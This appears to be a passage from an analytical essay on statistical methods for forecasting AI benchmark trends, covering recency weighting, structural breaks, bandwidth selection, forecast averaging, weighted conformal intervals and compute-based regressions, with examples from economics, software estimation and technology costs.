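*Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) derives a bound that helps explain why. It splits the forecast error into a learning error, which falls as the effective sample size grows, and a drift error. After a break, the bound on the drift error rises with the square of the fraction of old data in the window. A small fraction therefore raises the bound very little, and if there are few new observations, the first few old ones can add a good deal of precision.

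The same holds when fitting a line. In the six-score example, adding a fourth model to the three-model window makes the forecast 2 points too low but reduces its variance from 2.3σ² to 1.5σ². The four-model window therefore has the smaller expected squared error when σ is above about 2.2 points.

According to Pesaran and Timmermann, a forecaster should use more of the data from before a break when the break is small, when few observations have arrived since, or when noise increased at the break. In the last case, the old scores follow an outdated trend but are less noisy than the new ones. Their result assumes no further break before the date of the forecast.

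Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, replaced the choice of window with a choice of weights. Economists use "structural break" for a sudden change in any coefficient, including the level, and the simplest case is a constant level that shifts once. Let λ be the size of the shift divided by σ. If the weights add up to 1, the expected squared forecast error, in units of σ², is

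1 + λ² (total weight on old observations)² + Σ w_i²

The 1 is the noise in the new observation itself, the second term is squared bias and the third is variance. Minimising the sum gives one weight to every old observation and a larger one to every new observation, in the ratio

w_new / w_old = 1 + n_old λ²

where n_old is the number of old observations. Suppose there are ten old observations and four new ones, and the shift equals one standard deviation of the noise. Each new observation should get eleven times the weight of an old one, which leaves the ten old ones with 19% of the total. The table gives the expected squared error for shifts of three sizes. The exponential weights halve with every two observations.

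| Shift (standard deviations of noise) | Equal weights | New observations only | Exponential weights | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.11 | 1.25 | 1.41 | 1.24 |

For the smallest shift, even equal weights work better than dropping the old data. The exponential weights do reasonably well throughout without using the date of the shift, but they do clearly worse than the new observations alone when the shift is large. A milder discount can do much worse. Pesaran and colleagues calculated a case in which a shift of two standard deviations came five observations before the end of a record of 100. Optimal weights cut the expected squared error by 74% relative to equal weights, while exponential weights that fell by 5% per observation cut it by only 13%.

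When a trend against release date changes slope without jumping, models released just before the break are still close to the new line, and older models lie further and further from it. Weights that fall smoothly with age suit that pattern better than a single weight for every old model. The result that step-shaped weights are optimal assumes that the predictor fluctuates around a fixed level and that the forecast is only one period ahead.

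With two breaks, the best weights may not fall with age. In an example from Pesaran and colleagues, the oldest 30 of 100 observations are biased in one direction and the next 30 are biased more strongly in the other. The optimal weights for the oldest, middle and newest groups are in the ratio 91 to 31 to 76. The oldest data get the most weight because their bias partly cancels the middle group's. Kernel weights can't produce this pattern because they are defined so that they never rise with age.

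### When nobody knows the date of the break

To calculate the optimal weights, forecasters need the date and size of the break, which they usually have to estimate. When Pesaran and colleagues simulated a shift of half a standard deviation near the end of 100 observations, weights based on the estimated date and size gave errors 2% larger than equal weights did, and using only the data after the estimated break gave errors 4% larger. For a shift of two standard deviations, both methods cut the error by 68%, because a large break is easy to find.

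Pesaran and Timmermann had the same difficulty. For one small break in their simulations, the estimated date averaged observation 16, but the true date was observation 25. Their method for trading bias against variance should in theory do better than using only the data after the estimated break, but it generally did slightly worse. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, reported smaller errors from giving each interval between breaks its own weight, but that method also requires the break dates.

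One way round the problem is to average the optimal weights over all possible break dates. If every date is equally likely, Pesaran and colleagues show that for a long record the weight on observation t of n is roughly proportional to

−log(1 − t/n)

with the newest observation getting the same weight as the one before it. The average of many steps at different dates is a smooth curve that falls with age. This is probably the best theoretical argument for kernel weights after a break, since it derives them from ignorance of the date. In a record of eighteen models, the ninth would get 24% of the newest model's weight and the oldest 2%. In the simulation with the small shift, these weights cut the error by 5% relative to equal weights.

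Pesaran and colleagues give a separate justification for exponential weights, showing that if a level follows a random walk, the optimal weights in a long record are close to exponential. The weights' half-life depends on the size of the typical step relative to the noise. It is about seven observations when the typical step is a tenth the size of the noise, and about 1.4 when it is half the size of the noise.

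### Jumps

In a jump, the trend moves up or down by a fixed amount and continues at its old slope. This can happen when a new model family enters the data. A single straight line can't represent a step, so when one is fitted across a jump, the change in level shows up as a change in slope. If the jump is upward, the fitted line passes above the scores just before it and below those just after it.

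For evenly spaced models, an upward jump of J points that happened m years ago raises the slope of a window of h years by

6·J·m·(h − m) / h³

as long as the window reaches back past the jump. Suppose the jump was 5 points, six months ago. Leaving noise aside, the errors are as follows.

| Window (years) | Slope too high by (points per year) | Forecast error one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 too low |
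| 1.2 | 6.1 | 6.8 too high |
| 0.75 | 8.9 | 10.6 too high |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Shortening the window makes the slope worse until the window is one and a half times the jump's age. The jump stops distorting the slope only when the window excludes it. The three-year forecast is partly lucky, because the line starts below the new level and its extra steepness happens to make up most of the difference after a year. Still, a forecaster who chose a 1.2-year window as a good compromise for drift would be far off.

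Smooth weights have the same problem in a milder form. Under an exponential kernel, the 5-point jump raises the estimated slope by 0.8 points a year with a half-life of one year, by 2.4 with six months and by 4.8 with three months. No half-life removes the error completely. Nishi found a related theoretical limit. A kernel fit can handle sudden changes as if they were smooth up to a certain size, which depends on the bandwidth, but larger changes bias it.

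This problem also occurs in air-quality data. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023), written for an international assessment of ozone, gives an example in which a line fitted to the whole record falls by 0.46 parts per billion per decade, a decline it attributes to an abrupt drop in the average level. Where both level and trend change, it recommends fitting a separate trend on each side of the change, with an offset between them.

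If the level changed but the slope didn't, a forecaster can do better by fitting two levels and one shared slope, so that all the old models still help to estimate the slope. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) calls this a partial structural change and notes that holding some coefficients fixed can make the estimates more precise. In the example above, with eight models a year and σ = 2, the slope's standard error is 0.6 points a year if it is shared across three years of models, compared with 6.9 if the line is fitted only to the four models since the jump.

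Using a shared slope assumes that the pace didn't change. Four models are too few to check this, since a slope estimate with an error of 6.9 is compatible with almost any plausible pace. Soon after a sudden rise in scores, a forecaster therefore has to judge from other evidence whether the rise was a jump or a break. That judgment may affect the forecast more than the bandwidth does.

### The objection that a short window chases noise

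A sceptic could say that recent models always seem to be on a new trend, and that a forecast from a short window just extrapolates chance variation. With σ = 2 and eight models a year, a 1.2-year window estimates the slope with a standard error of 1.9 points a year. An estimate of 12 would therefore not be unusual even if the true slope were a constant 10.

Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, found that the data since the 1970s fitted a steady warming trend plus noise, with no significant slowdown or acceleration. Many people had believed that warming slowed after 1998, and then that three record years in a row from 2014 showed it was speeding up. A forecaster who relied on short windows of recent data would have changed the projected rate of warming twice, without good reason either time.

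For drift, the formulas above show that, with the same noise and release rate, the 1.2-year window estimates the slope better than the three-year window only if c is above about 0.66. At that threshold, the slope changes by 1.3 points a year every year. If it changes more slowly, the sceptic is right to prefer the longer window. If the eight releases provide only as much information as four independent ones because some models are related, the threshold for c rises to about 0.93.

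Near the threshold, the scores can't reliably show whether the trend is curving. A quadratic fitted to three years of such data estimates c with a standard error of about 0.61, so a true value of 0.66 would be only about one standard error from zero. If c is 2, the curvature is more than three standard errors from zero, and the shorter window halves the error in the slope. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) goes further, arguing that drift is usually undetectable from the data alone because any conclusion depends on how the analyst divided the record. That seems too strong for large changes, but it fits the borderline cases well.

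Simulations also give the objection some support when data are scarce. Pesaran and colleagues simulated a slowly changing level for which the ideal exponential weights fall by 5% with each older observation. When the rate of decay had to be estimated, exponential weights gave errors 4% larger than equal weights with 50 observations, but 11% smaller with 200. Epoch AI's sample has only eighteen frontier models, although a trend in capability may change faster than the simulated level.

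In *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, Boot and Pick (2019) developed a test of whether modelling a break improves the forecast and applied it to many macroeconomic series. They too found that breaks that mattered for forecasting were much rarer than standard tests suggested, so even a real break can be too small to justify giving up the older data.

Short windows can also make a forecast look too certain, because a quiet recent period gives a low estimate of the noise. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) notes that in the financial crisis, the short windows in use did not reflect past turbulence. A forecaster can fit the line with a short bandwidth and still estimate σ from the scatter around a smooth curve through the whole record.

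## Choosing the bandwidth, and direct tests in other fields

The formulas for the best window require the forecaster to know how sharply the trend bends and how noisy the scores are. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate both from the same few models used in the fit, or use past forecasts to find out which bandwidth works.

### Choosing a bandwidth without using the future

A forecaster at date T who wants to predict the best score one year ahead can choose a bandwidth with a rolling-origin test, using only data available at T. The forecaster tests a few candidate bandwidths, including the uniform fit, by making one-year forecasts from earlier dates. The last of these dates is a year before T, so every outcome is already known. The forecaster then refits the candidate with the lowest average squared error to all the data up to T and uses it to make the real forecast.

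To find out whether kernel weighting beats a uniform fit, the forecaster must repeat this bandwidth selection at every date of an outer rolling-origin test. Choosing the bandwidth once from the whole record and then measuring errors on that record would let later data influence earlier forecasts.

Pesaran and Timmermann, who proposed this kind of selection for windows, advise a minimum window of two to three times as many observations as unknown coefficients. A line has two coefficients, so the minimum is four to six models. With a kernel, the same minimum can apply to the effective sample size.

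Every candidate bandwidth must also be tested on the same target models. *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability* (Hirano and Wright, 2018) shows that if the targets change with the window, the unpredictable noise in the targets no longer cancels out of the comparison and outweighs the differences between windows. A bandwidth that predicts the next release well may also be too short for a forecast one year ahead. Frontier models arrive every two to three months in Epoch AI's record, so an error in the slope has about five times as long to grow over a year.

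The six scores from the earlier example (0, 3, 6, 9, 16 and 23) show how the selection works. A forecaster in period 5 can test each rule on periods 4 and 5 before using it to forecast period 6, when the true score will be 30.

| Rule | Forecast for period 4 (true score 16) | Forecast for period 5 (true score 23) | Mean squared error | Forecast for period 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform fit | 12 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 25.2 |
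| Weights that halve each period | 12 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 27.9 |
| Last three models | 12 | 20.3 | 11.6 | 30.0 |
| Last two models | 12 | 23.0 | 8.0 | 30.0 |

Every rule gives the same forecast for period 4, because the first four scores lie on one line and every rule extends it. The choice therefore depends on a single forecast, which favours the shortest window. That window happens to be right here because the example has no noise. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, a forecast from the last two models would have a standard error of 4.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the halving weights.

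### Why eighteen models rarely settle the choice

Epoch AI's record is too short for even two one-year tests that don't overlap. Five frontier models, about the minimum for fitting a line, had come out by the end of August 2024, and the record ends in June 2026. One-year forecasts can therefore start only between September 2024 and June 2025.

Telling similar bandwidths apart takes far more forecasts. Suppose two bandwidths give normally distributed forecast errors with a correlation of 0.9, and one has a true mean squared error 20% higher than the other. The observed difference would reach two standard errors only after about 100 independent forecasts. If the true mean squared error were instead twice as high, it would take about 14.

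With so little evidence, the selected bandwidth depends largely on chance. Hirano and Wright studied changes in a relationship that are too small for statistical tests to detect reliably. When a coefficient followed a random walk, the best fixed window dropped none of the record, 65% of it or 83% of it, depending on how fast the coefficient moved. The windows selected from past forecast errors varied widely, with clusters at the whole record and at the shortest window allowed. For exponential weights, the selected rate of decay was often zero, which gives the uniform fit.

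Hirano and Wright propose a less erratic rule. It gives each possible starting date a weight of e^(−C/2σ²), where C is the window's sum of squared errors in the inner test and σ² is the variance of the noise. The forecaster then uses the weighted average of the starting dates. A window that did slightly worse than the best one gets nearly as much weight. In their calculations, the resulting forecasts had good error properties and the starting dates did not cluster at the extremes. However, averaging pulls the starting date towards the middle of the record even when the best one is elsewhere.

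Other methods choose a bandwidth without holding back data. In *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction*, Lee, Xu and Xie (2024) warn that cross-validation can perform worse when observations depend on one another, and they use an information criterion instead, which adds a penalty for flexibility to the error on the fitted data. But such a criterion measures how well a curve describes past data and doesn't test how well it predicts a year ahead.

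*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) proposes keeping a long window unless its estimate differs too much from a shorter window's. In its example, an average shifts after 250 of 500 observations, so the long window's estimate falls halfway between the old and new averages. The method switches to the recent half if the squared difference between the two windows' estimates exceeds a threshold. With nine models in each half, as in Epoch AI's record, the difference between the two halves' averages would have a standard error of about half the noise in a single score, so only a shift about as large as that noise would be detectable.

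### Averaging over windows

Forecasters can avoid choosing a single window by averaging forecasts made from several windows. The squared error of the average never exceeds the average of the squared errors, so averaging is at least as good as picking one of the windows at random.

In the six-score example, windows of three, four, five and six models give forecasts of 30.0, 28.0, 26.4 and 25.2 for period 6, which average 27.4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the typical (root mean squared) error of this average is 3.4 points, leaving aside the noise in the new score itself. The typical error is 3.1 points for the best single window, 5.1 for the worst and 4.0 for one picked at random. Averaging is slightly less accurate than using the best window, but the forecaster can't identify that window, and averaging avoids the risk of picking the worst.

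*Forecast combination across estimation windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2011) proved a stronger result for random walks whose drift changes and for regressions whose slope breaks. Averaging over windows gives a lower bias and a lower root mean squared error than a single window for all but the smallest breaks. *Forecasting Random Walks Under Drift Instability* (Pesaran and Pick, 2008) found something similar for exponential weights, so a forecaster can also average over half-lives.

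Averaging over windows is closely related to kernel weighting. Suppose a forecaster estimates a constant level from the last observation, the last two, the last three and so on up to all n, then averages the n estimates. The newest observation is in every window, while the oldest is only in the longest. The jth observation from the end gets a total weight of about log(n/j)/n, which is the same logarithmic curve that Pesaran and colleagues derived for a break at an unknown date. The correspondence is looser for a fitted line, because each window also has its own slope.

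The choice of windows still matters. According to *LASSO Principal Component Averaging* (2022), extending a window from 727 to 728 days barely changes the forecast, so an average over every possible length contains many nearly identical long-window forecasts and only a few distinct short-window ones, which are also noisier. Averaging over a few well-spaced bandwidths avoids this. For Epoch AI's eighteen frontier models, half-lives of six months, one year and two years would give effective sample sizes of about 8, 13 and 16 if the releases were evenly spaced.

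Pesaran and Timmermann suggest weighting the windows either equally or in inverse proportion to their past error. Equal weights are safer for AI data, which has both small samples and structural changes. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that small samples make estimated weights unreliable, and that structural changes tend to harm elaborate combinations more than a simple average.

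### Prediction intervals when recent errors count more

A forecast also needs an interval, and the errors of old forecasts may be a poor guide to the errors of new ones. Conformal prediction builds an interval from the sizes of past errors without assuming they are normally distributed. With n past errors ranked from smallest to largest, a 90% interval extends on either side of the forecast by the size of the error whose rank is 0.9(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number. The guarantee of 90% coverage assumes that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and a changing trend breaks that assumption.

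Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let recent errors count more. Each past error gets a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the unknown new error gets a weight of 1 and counts as infinitely large. The interval's half-width is the smallest value Q for which errors no larger than Q hold at least 90% of the total weight. The loss of coverage is then at most

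Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i)

where d_i, between 0 and 1, measures how much the distribution of the data would change if observation i and the new one swapped places. Small weights on observations unlike the new one therefore keep the loss small. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the forecaster sets these weights in advance, without looking at the data.

In small samples, the method can produce infinitely wide intervals. It treats the new error as infinite, so a 90% interval is finite only if the weights on past errors add up to at least 9. With twelve past errors and exponential weights, the weights must take at least 15 observations to halve to reach that sum, which is longer than the record and barely favours recent errors. An 80% interval needs a sum of only 4, so the weights can halve about every 3.4 observations. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable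 Panel Data* (2026) replaces the infinite width with the largest past error, which gives a usable interval but loses the original guarantee in those cases.

The bound on lost coverage isn't much help with a recent break either. Barber and colleagues show that if the weights fall by a factor ρ with each observation and the data changed abruptly k observations ago, the loss is at most ρ^k. With ρ at 0.955, the fastest decay possible with twelve errors, and a break five observations ago, the bound is 79 percentage points.

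### A direct test on simulated data and electricity

Barber and colleagues also compare a kernel-weighted line with a uniform one. They ran three methods on simulated data: a uniform fit with equally weighted errors, a uniform fit with more weight on recent errors, and a weighted fit with the same weights on errors. In both the weighted fit and the weighted errors, each observation got 1% less weight than the next one. Each simulation had 2,000 observations, and the table averages over 200 runs.

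They then repeated the comparison on 3,444 observations of electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999, using prices and demand as predictors. As a control, they shuffled the data into random order, which removes any change over time. Each cell gives the share of outcomes inside the 90% interval, followed by its average width.

| Data | Uniform fit, equal weights on errors | Uniform fit, recent errors weighted | Weighted fit, recent errors weighted |
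|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation without change | 90.0%, 3.31 | 90.7%, 3.39 | 90.7%, 3.42 |
| Simulation with two sudden changes | 83.5%, 5.99 | 88.4%, 6.83 | 90.6%, 4.13 |
| Simulation with gradual drift | 83.8%, 3.73 | 88.8%, 4.29 | 90.7%, 3.45 |
| Electricity | 85.2%, 0.565 | 89.0%, 0.606 | 89.3%, 0.527 |
| Electricity, shuffled | 89.9%, 0.639 | 90.8%, 0.652 | 90.8%, 0.663 |

Weighting only the errors restored most of the lost coverage by widening the intervals. Weighting the fit as well made the forecasts more accurate, so the intervals were narrower than the uniform method's while coverage stayed near the target. When nothing changed over time, the weights made the intervals 3% to 4% wider. After each sudden change, the weighted fit's intervals were too wide for a time, because large errors from before the fit had adapted still counted.

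These are the clearest results in favour of kernel weighting, but the conditions were favourable. Weights that fall by 1% per observation have a half-life of 69 observations and an effective sample size of about 199. No AI record has close to that many observations. The predictors also kept returning to much the same range of values, so the fitted lines rarely had to extend far beyond the data, whereas a forecast against release date always does.

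### Software projects: an apparent reversal

Software engineering researchers tested kernel-weighted regression on samples closer in size to AI records and reported the opposite result. In *Testing the Stationarity Assumption in Software Effort Estimation Datasets*, Bosu, MacDonell and Whigham (2020) used the size and other features of software projects to predict how much work each would take, drawing on three datasets of past projects. The journal version added two more datasets.

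| Dataset | Projects | Years | Origin | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA93 | 93 | 1971–1987 | Five NASA centres, 14 types of application | Nonstationary |
| Desharnais | 77 | 1983–1988 | Ten Canadian organisations | Nearly stationary |
| Kitchenham | 105 | 1994–1999 | One company, one client | Mixed |
| Maxwell | 62 | 1985–1994 | One Finnish bank | Mixed |
| XBC | 16 | 1999–2001 | One company | Mostly stationary |

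They fitted a regression to the earliest projects, used it to predict the next year's projects, then added those projects to the data and repeated. For XBC, they predicted all the remaining projects each time. Each project's weight depended on the years since its completion. They tried Gaussian, Epanechnikov and triangular kernels with bandwidths from 1 to 100 years, although on three datasets the minimum for the Epanechnikov and triangular kernels had to be 5, 8 or 17 years. Their error measure was the variance of the residuals divided by the variance of the actual values, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting a constant. In their graphs, the error was below 1 for most years with both kinds of fit. Both had errors below 0.2 on the last NASA93 test year but did badly for 1980 and 1983, with the error for 1980 above 1.

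They concluded that uniform models were more accurate on nonstationary data, that the two kinds of model were about equally accurate on stationary data, and that the choice of kernel made no difference. The first conclusion is the opposite of what we would expect if recency weights help when a relationship changes.

The way they detected nonstationarity explains most of the puzzle. They plotted the error against the bandwidth and found where the weighted model's curve met the uniform model's. They then read off how many years of projects a kernel of that bandwidth would cover. If that was more years than the training data contained, they called the process nonstationary. For NASA93 projects up to 1979, the curves met at a bandwidth of about 5, which they matched to 15 years of projects. The training data covered only seven years, so they called the process nonstationary.

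By this definition, data are nonstationary when short bandwidths give larger errors than the uniform fit and only very long bandwidths match its accuracy. The conclusion that uniform models do better on nonstationary data therefore nearly restates the definition.

The emphasis on training data makes this worse. Bosu and colleagues say that they stress errors on the projects used to fit the model, because they want to identify stationarity. A uniform fit has the smallest possible sum of squared errors on those projects by construction, so a weighted line can't beat it on that measure, however well it forecasts. (Bosu and colleagues often fitted logarithms and converted back before measuring errors, which leaves room for the slight exceptions they found in the Desharnais data.)

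In the six-score example, the uniform line has a training error of 0.05 on their measure, and the line with halving weights has 0.10. As the bandwidth grows, the weighted line's error falls towards the uniform line's. The uniform forecast for period 6 misses by 4.8 points and the weighted one by 2.1, but a researcher following their procedure would probably conclude that the data are nonstationary and that the uniform model is more accurate.

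Another weakness of the measure is that the variance of the residuals leaves out their average, so a model that underestimates every project in a year by 500 hours gets a perfect score. A fit that gives old data too much weight tends to make this kind of error.

On the projects held back for testing, the weighted and uniform models made almost identical predictions for the Desharnais, Maxwell and XBC data. This tie doesn't favor uniform models, and the range of bandwidths made it likely. At a bandwidth of 50 years, a seven-year-old project still has 99% of full weight under the Gaussian kernel and 86% under the triangular. For XBC, where time was measured in months, each month was coded as 0.1, so a ten-month-old project had more than 99% of full Gaussian weight at a bandwidth of 10. The range of bandwidths also weakens the finding that the choice of kernel didn't matter, since all the kernels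 are nearly flat over most of that range.

Small samples and mixed projects may also have contributed. A fit to the first seven XBC projects leaves little room for discounting, and in so small a sample, noise alone can make a short bandwidth do badly. In the journal version's abstract, Bosu and colleagues claim that heterogeneity overrides the effect of stationarity, which would be highly relevant to AI models from different families. But they inferred heterogeneity afterwards from descriptions of the projects, without measuring or varying it. To their surprise, the Desharnais data, from ten organisations, came out nearly stationary. In the conference version, they acknowledge that the limited data can't show whether the datasets really are stationary.

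### Moving windows on the same kind of data

Earlier studies of software effort, summarised by Bosu and colleagues, are more favourable to using recent data. Amasaki found that models fitted to a moving window of recent projects beat models fitted to all past projects on both the Kitchenham and the Maxwell data. Kernel weights had seemed to make no difference on these two datasets, among others, which suggests that the flat weights or the error measure hid a real effect. Lokan and Mendes found a significant improvement from moving windows on a large international collection of projects, but not on a Finnish one.

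Amasaki and Lokan came closest to a proper test of smooth weights. They applied the same kernels inside moving windows and found that weighted fits were more accurate than unweighted ones in large windows, but less accurate in small ones. The formulas for drift predict this pattern. A large window contains old projects worth discounting. A small window already excludes them, so further discounting only reduces the effective sample size. A forecaster who already limits an AI trend to models released since September 2024 should therefore expect little benefit from adding a short kernel.

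Later work selects projects for relevance as well as recency. *Investigating the Significance of the Bellwether Effect to Improve Software Effort Prediction* (2021) looks for projects that are both recent and relevant to the one being predicted, and weights them by age. Another study split NASA93 and a similar dataset into older and newer projects. It found that many of the older ones were still useful when selected by their features, and advised against discarding old data. Age was a poor measure of relevance in those datasets, and it may be for AI models too.

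### Economic forecasts

Economists have tested recency weights more often than anyone else, with mixed results. In a large comparison by Clark and McCracken, averages over models were consistently among the best methods, while fixed rolling windows and discounted least squares (regression with exponential weights) were consistently among the worst. Other economists recommend rolling regressions. Pesaran and Pick found that averaging forecasts over windows gave smaller errors than some competing methods for weekly returns on 20 stock index futures.

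The poor record of discounted least squares is a warning, because a forecaster would apply the same method to AI scores. But stock returns and most economic growth rates are far noisier, relative to their predictable part, than AI capability scores. More noise favours longer windows, so a bandwidth that is too short for economic data may still suit an AI trend. The advantage of averaging is more likely to apply to AI, because it comes from uncertainty about the right window, and AI forecasters are at least as uncertain about that as economic forecasters.

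### Technology costs

The closest parallel to an AI trend line is the long decline in the cost of many technologies, which is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to polystyrene, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each past year, they forecast later costs using only the five yearly changes up to that point, then compared the resulting 8,212 forecasts with the actual costs.

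They didn't fit a line. Their forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the average yearly change over the last m years:

forecast of y, τ years ahead = latest y + τ × (average yearly change)

where y is the logarithm of cost. If y follows a random walk with a constant drift and independent yearly shocks, the expected squared error, in units of the variance of one year's shock, is

τ + τ²/m

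The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated rate. For a ten-year forecast, the total is 35 with m = 4 and 16.25 with m = 16. If the rate of progress were drifting, the longer window would include outdated rates and lose some of this advantage.

Farmer and Lafond compared windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 years. Errors fell with each increase, roughly as they would if the rate of progress were constant. They had noted that a shorter window, or an average that gives older data less weight, could do better if the rate changed, but the 16-year window did best. Few of the series were long enough to test longer windows.

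Their chart exaggerates the gain from a longer window because they divided each error by the noise estimated from the same window. A four-year window often underestimates the noise by chance, which inflates the ratio. In their formula, this multiplies the measured error by 3 for m = 4 and by 1.15 for m = 16. For a ten-year forecast, moving from m = 4 to m = 16 should therefore reduce the measured error by a factor of 5.6, although the forecasts themselves improve by a factor of only 2.2.

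The result supports long windows only for the slope. For the level, Farmer and Lafond gave all the weight to the latest observation, which is the shortest bandwidth possible. They report that this gave more accurate forecasts on average than a regression line, especially at short horizons. In the six-score example, adding the average change over the whole record to the last score gives 23 + 4.6 = 27.6 for period 6, compared with 25.2 from the uniform line. This halves the error from 4.8 points to 2.4 without discounting the old changes. A forecaster of AI capabilities could likewise use recent models for the level and a longer record for the slope, which a single bandwidth doesn't allow.

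But starting a forecast from the latest score is riskier for AI than for costs. If costs follow a random walk, a shock that lowers the cost of solar panels this year lowers it in every later year too. An AI model's score may be high because of measurement error or because its developer's recipe suits the benchmarks, and the next record-setting model may not share either. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.58 points above Epoch AI's trend line, and a forecast that started from its score would include all 1.58 points at every horizon. Averaging the latest few deviations from the line would reduce this error, as long as the models don't all come from one family.

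The stable rates may not carry over to AI either. Farmer and Lafond used yearly data and forecast up to 20 years ahead, whereas Epoch AI's frontier record covers little more than three years and may include a change in how developers train models. Each of Farmer and Lafond's series also follows a single technology, but a series of AI records passes from one developer to another, so the change between two neighbouring scores combines general progress with the difference between two model families.

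## Compute as the predictor: what recency weighting can and cannot correct

Farmer and Lafond forecast costs from time alone. Forecasts of AI capabilities can use training compute instead. AI companies plan their spending on compute years ahead, so a forecast based on compute can account for a planned slowdown that a trend line against time would miss. But scores rise both because developers use more compute and because they use it better, and the two have grown together for years. A fit on compute alone therefore attributes both effects to compute, and giving recent models more weight mostly doesn't correct this.

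### What a fit on compute alone measures

Suppose that

score = a + b·c + g·t

where c is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and t is the release date in years. Here b is the gain from ten times more compute at a fixed date, and g is the yearly gain at fixed compute. Forecasters call that second gain algorithmic progress, though it also includes better data. It is a form of drift: the level of the line relating score to compute rises every year, while its slope stays at b.

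If frontier compute grows by k orders of magnitude a year, then c = c₀ + kt, so t = (c − c₀)/k. Substituting this for t gives

score = (a − g·c₀/k) + (b + g/k)·c

A fit on compute alone therefore gives a slope of b + g/k. With b = 5, g = 6 and k = 0.6, the apparent slope is 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, although compute contributes only 5. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, which is close to the value of k used here.

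Recency weighting leaves the slope at 15 because old and new models all lie on the same line, which any choice of weights returns. A kernel is meant to discount outdated levels, but here the change of level has become part of the slope and does not appear in the residuals. The forecast is also correct as long as k stays the same, since 15 × 0.6 and 5 × 0.6 + 6 both equal 9 points a year.

### When compute growth slows

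If compute growth slows to k = 0.3, the fit on compute alone predicts 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 points a year, but the true figure is 5 × 0.3 + 6 = 7.5. If compute growth speeds up to k = 0.9, the fit predicts 13.5 points a year, but the true figure is 10.5.

A slowdown in compute growth is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, runs will reach that limit around 2027. If everything else continued, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, or from 0.70 to 0.55 orders of magnitude. With b = 5 and g = 6, a fit on compute alone would then be 1.3 points a year too low, a much smaller error than in the halving example. Developers could compensate by using more chips. But Epoch AI also points out that once the top companies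 hold a much larger share of the world's AI compute, their growth will depend more directly on total compute production, which could slow it.

Recency weighting begins to help once models from the slower period come out. Those models lie on a new line with a slope of 5 + 6/0.3 = 25 points per tenfold increase in compute, and 25 × 0.3 gives the correct 7.5 points a year. The table shows the yearly gain each fit predicts, assuming evenly spaced releases and no noise.

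| Fit | At the slowdown | Six months later | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only, last three years weighted equally | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Compute only, exponential weights with a six-month half-life | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Compute only, last year weighted equally | 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
| Compute and date, last three years weighted equally | cannot be computed | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The exponential weights adapt slowly because old models far from the average have a large effect on the slope. The one-year window adapts fully after a year, but a forecaster could easily misread the slope's rise from 15 to 25 as compute becoming more productive, when b is still 5. If growth then returned to 0.6, this fit would predict 15 points a year instead of the true 9.

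Compute growth has departed from its pattern at least once, with GPT-5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT release was roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern. A fit on pretraining compute would have missed most of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.5, whatever caused it.

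### Adding a date term

The obvious remedy is to fit score on both compute and date. The difficulty is that if compute has grown at a perfectly steady rate, compute and date carry the same information, and many pairs of b and g fit equally well. Only models with more or less compute than the trend for their date can separate the two. If log compute has a standard deviation of s around its trend and the scores have noise σ, the standard error of b is about

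σ / (s√n)

With σ = 2 points, s = 0.3 (about a factor of two in compute) and 24 models over three years, the standard error of b is 1.4 points. The forecast is more precise than that suggests, because a fit that overestimates b also underestimates g, and the two errors mostly offset each other in the total b·k + g. An error in b affects the predicted pace only in proportion to the change in k. When k falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the date-and-compute fit predicts 7.5 points a year on average, with a standard error of 0.6. The fit on compute alone misses by at least 3 points, and more data would not correct this.

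Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating b separately. They compared models that share a training recipe but differ in size, so that algorithmic progress couldn't affect the comparison, and then estimated g from the frontier models. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models had enough data for the comparison. The table converts their results to gains per tenfold increase in compute and adds the yearly gain they imply at two rates of compute growth. Gains are in the units of the original index, on which GPT-5 scores about 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5.

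| Family used to estimate b | b | g | Yearly gain at k = 0.7 | Yearly gain at k = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

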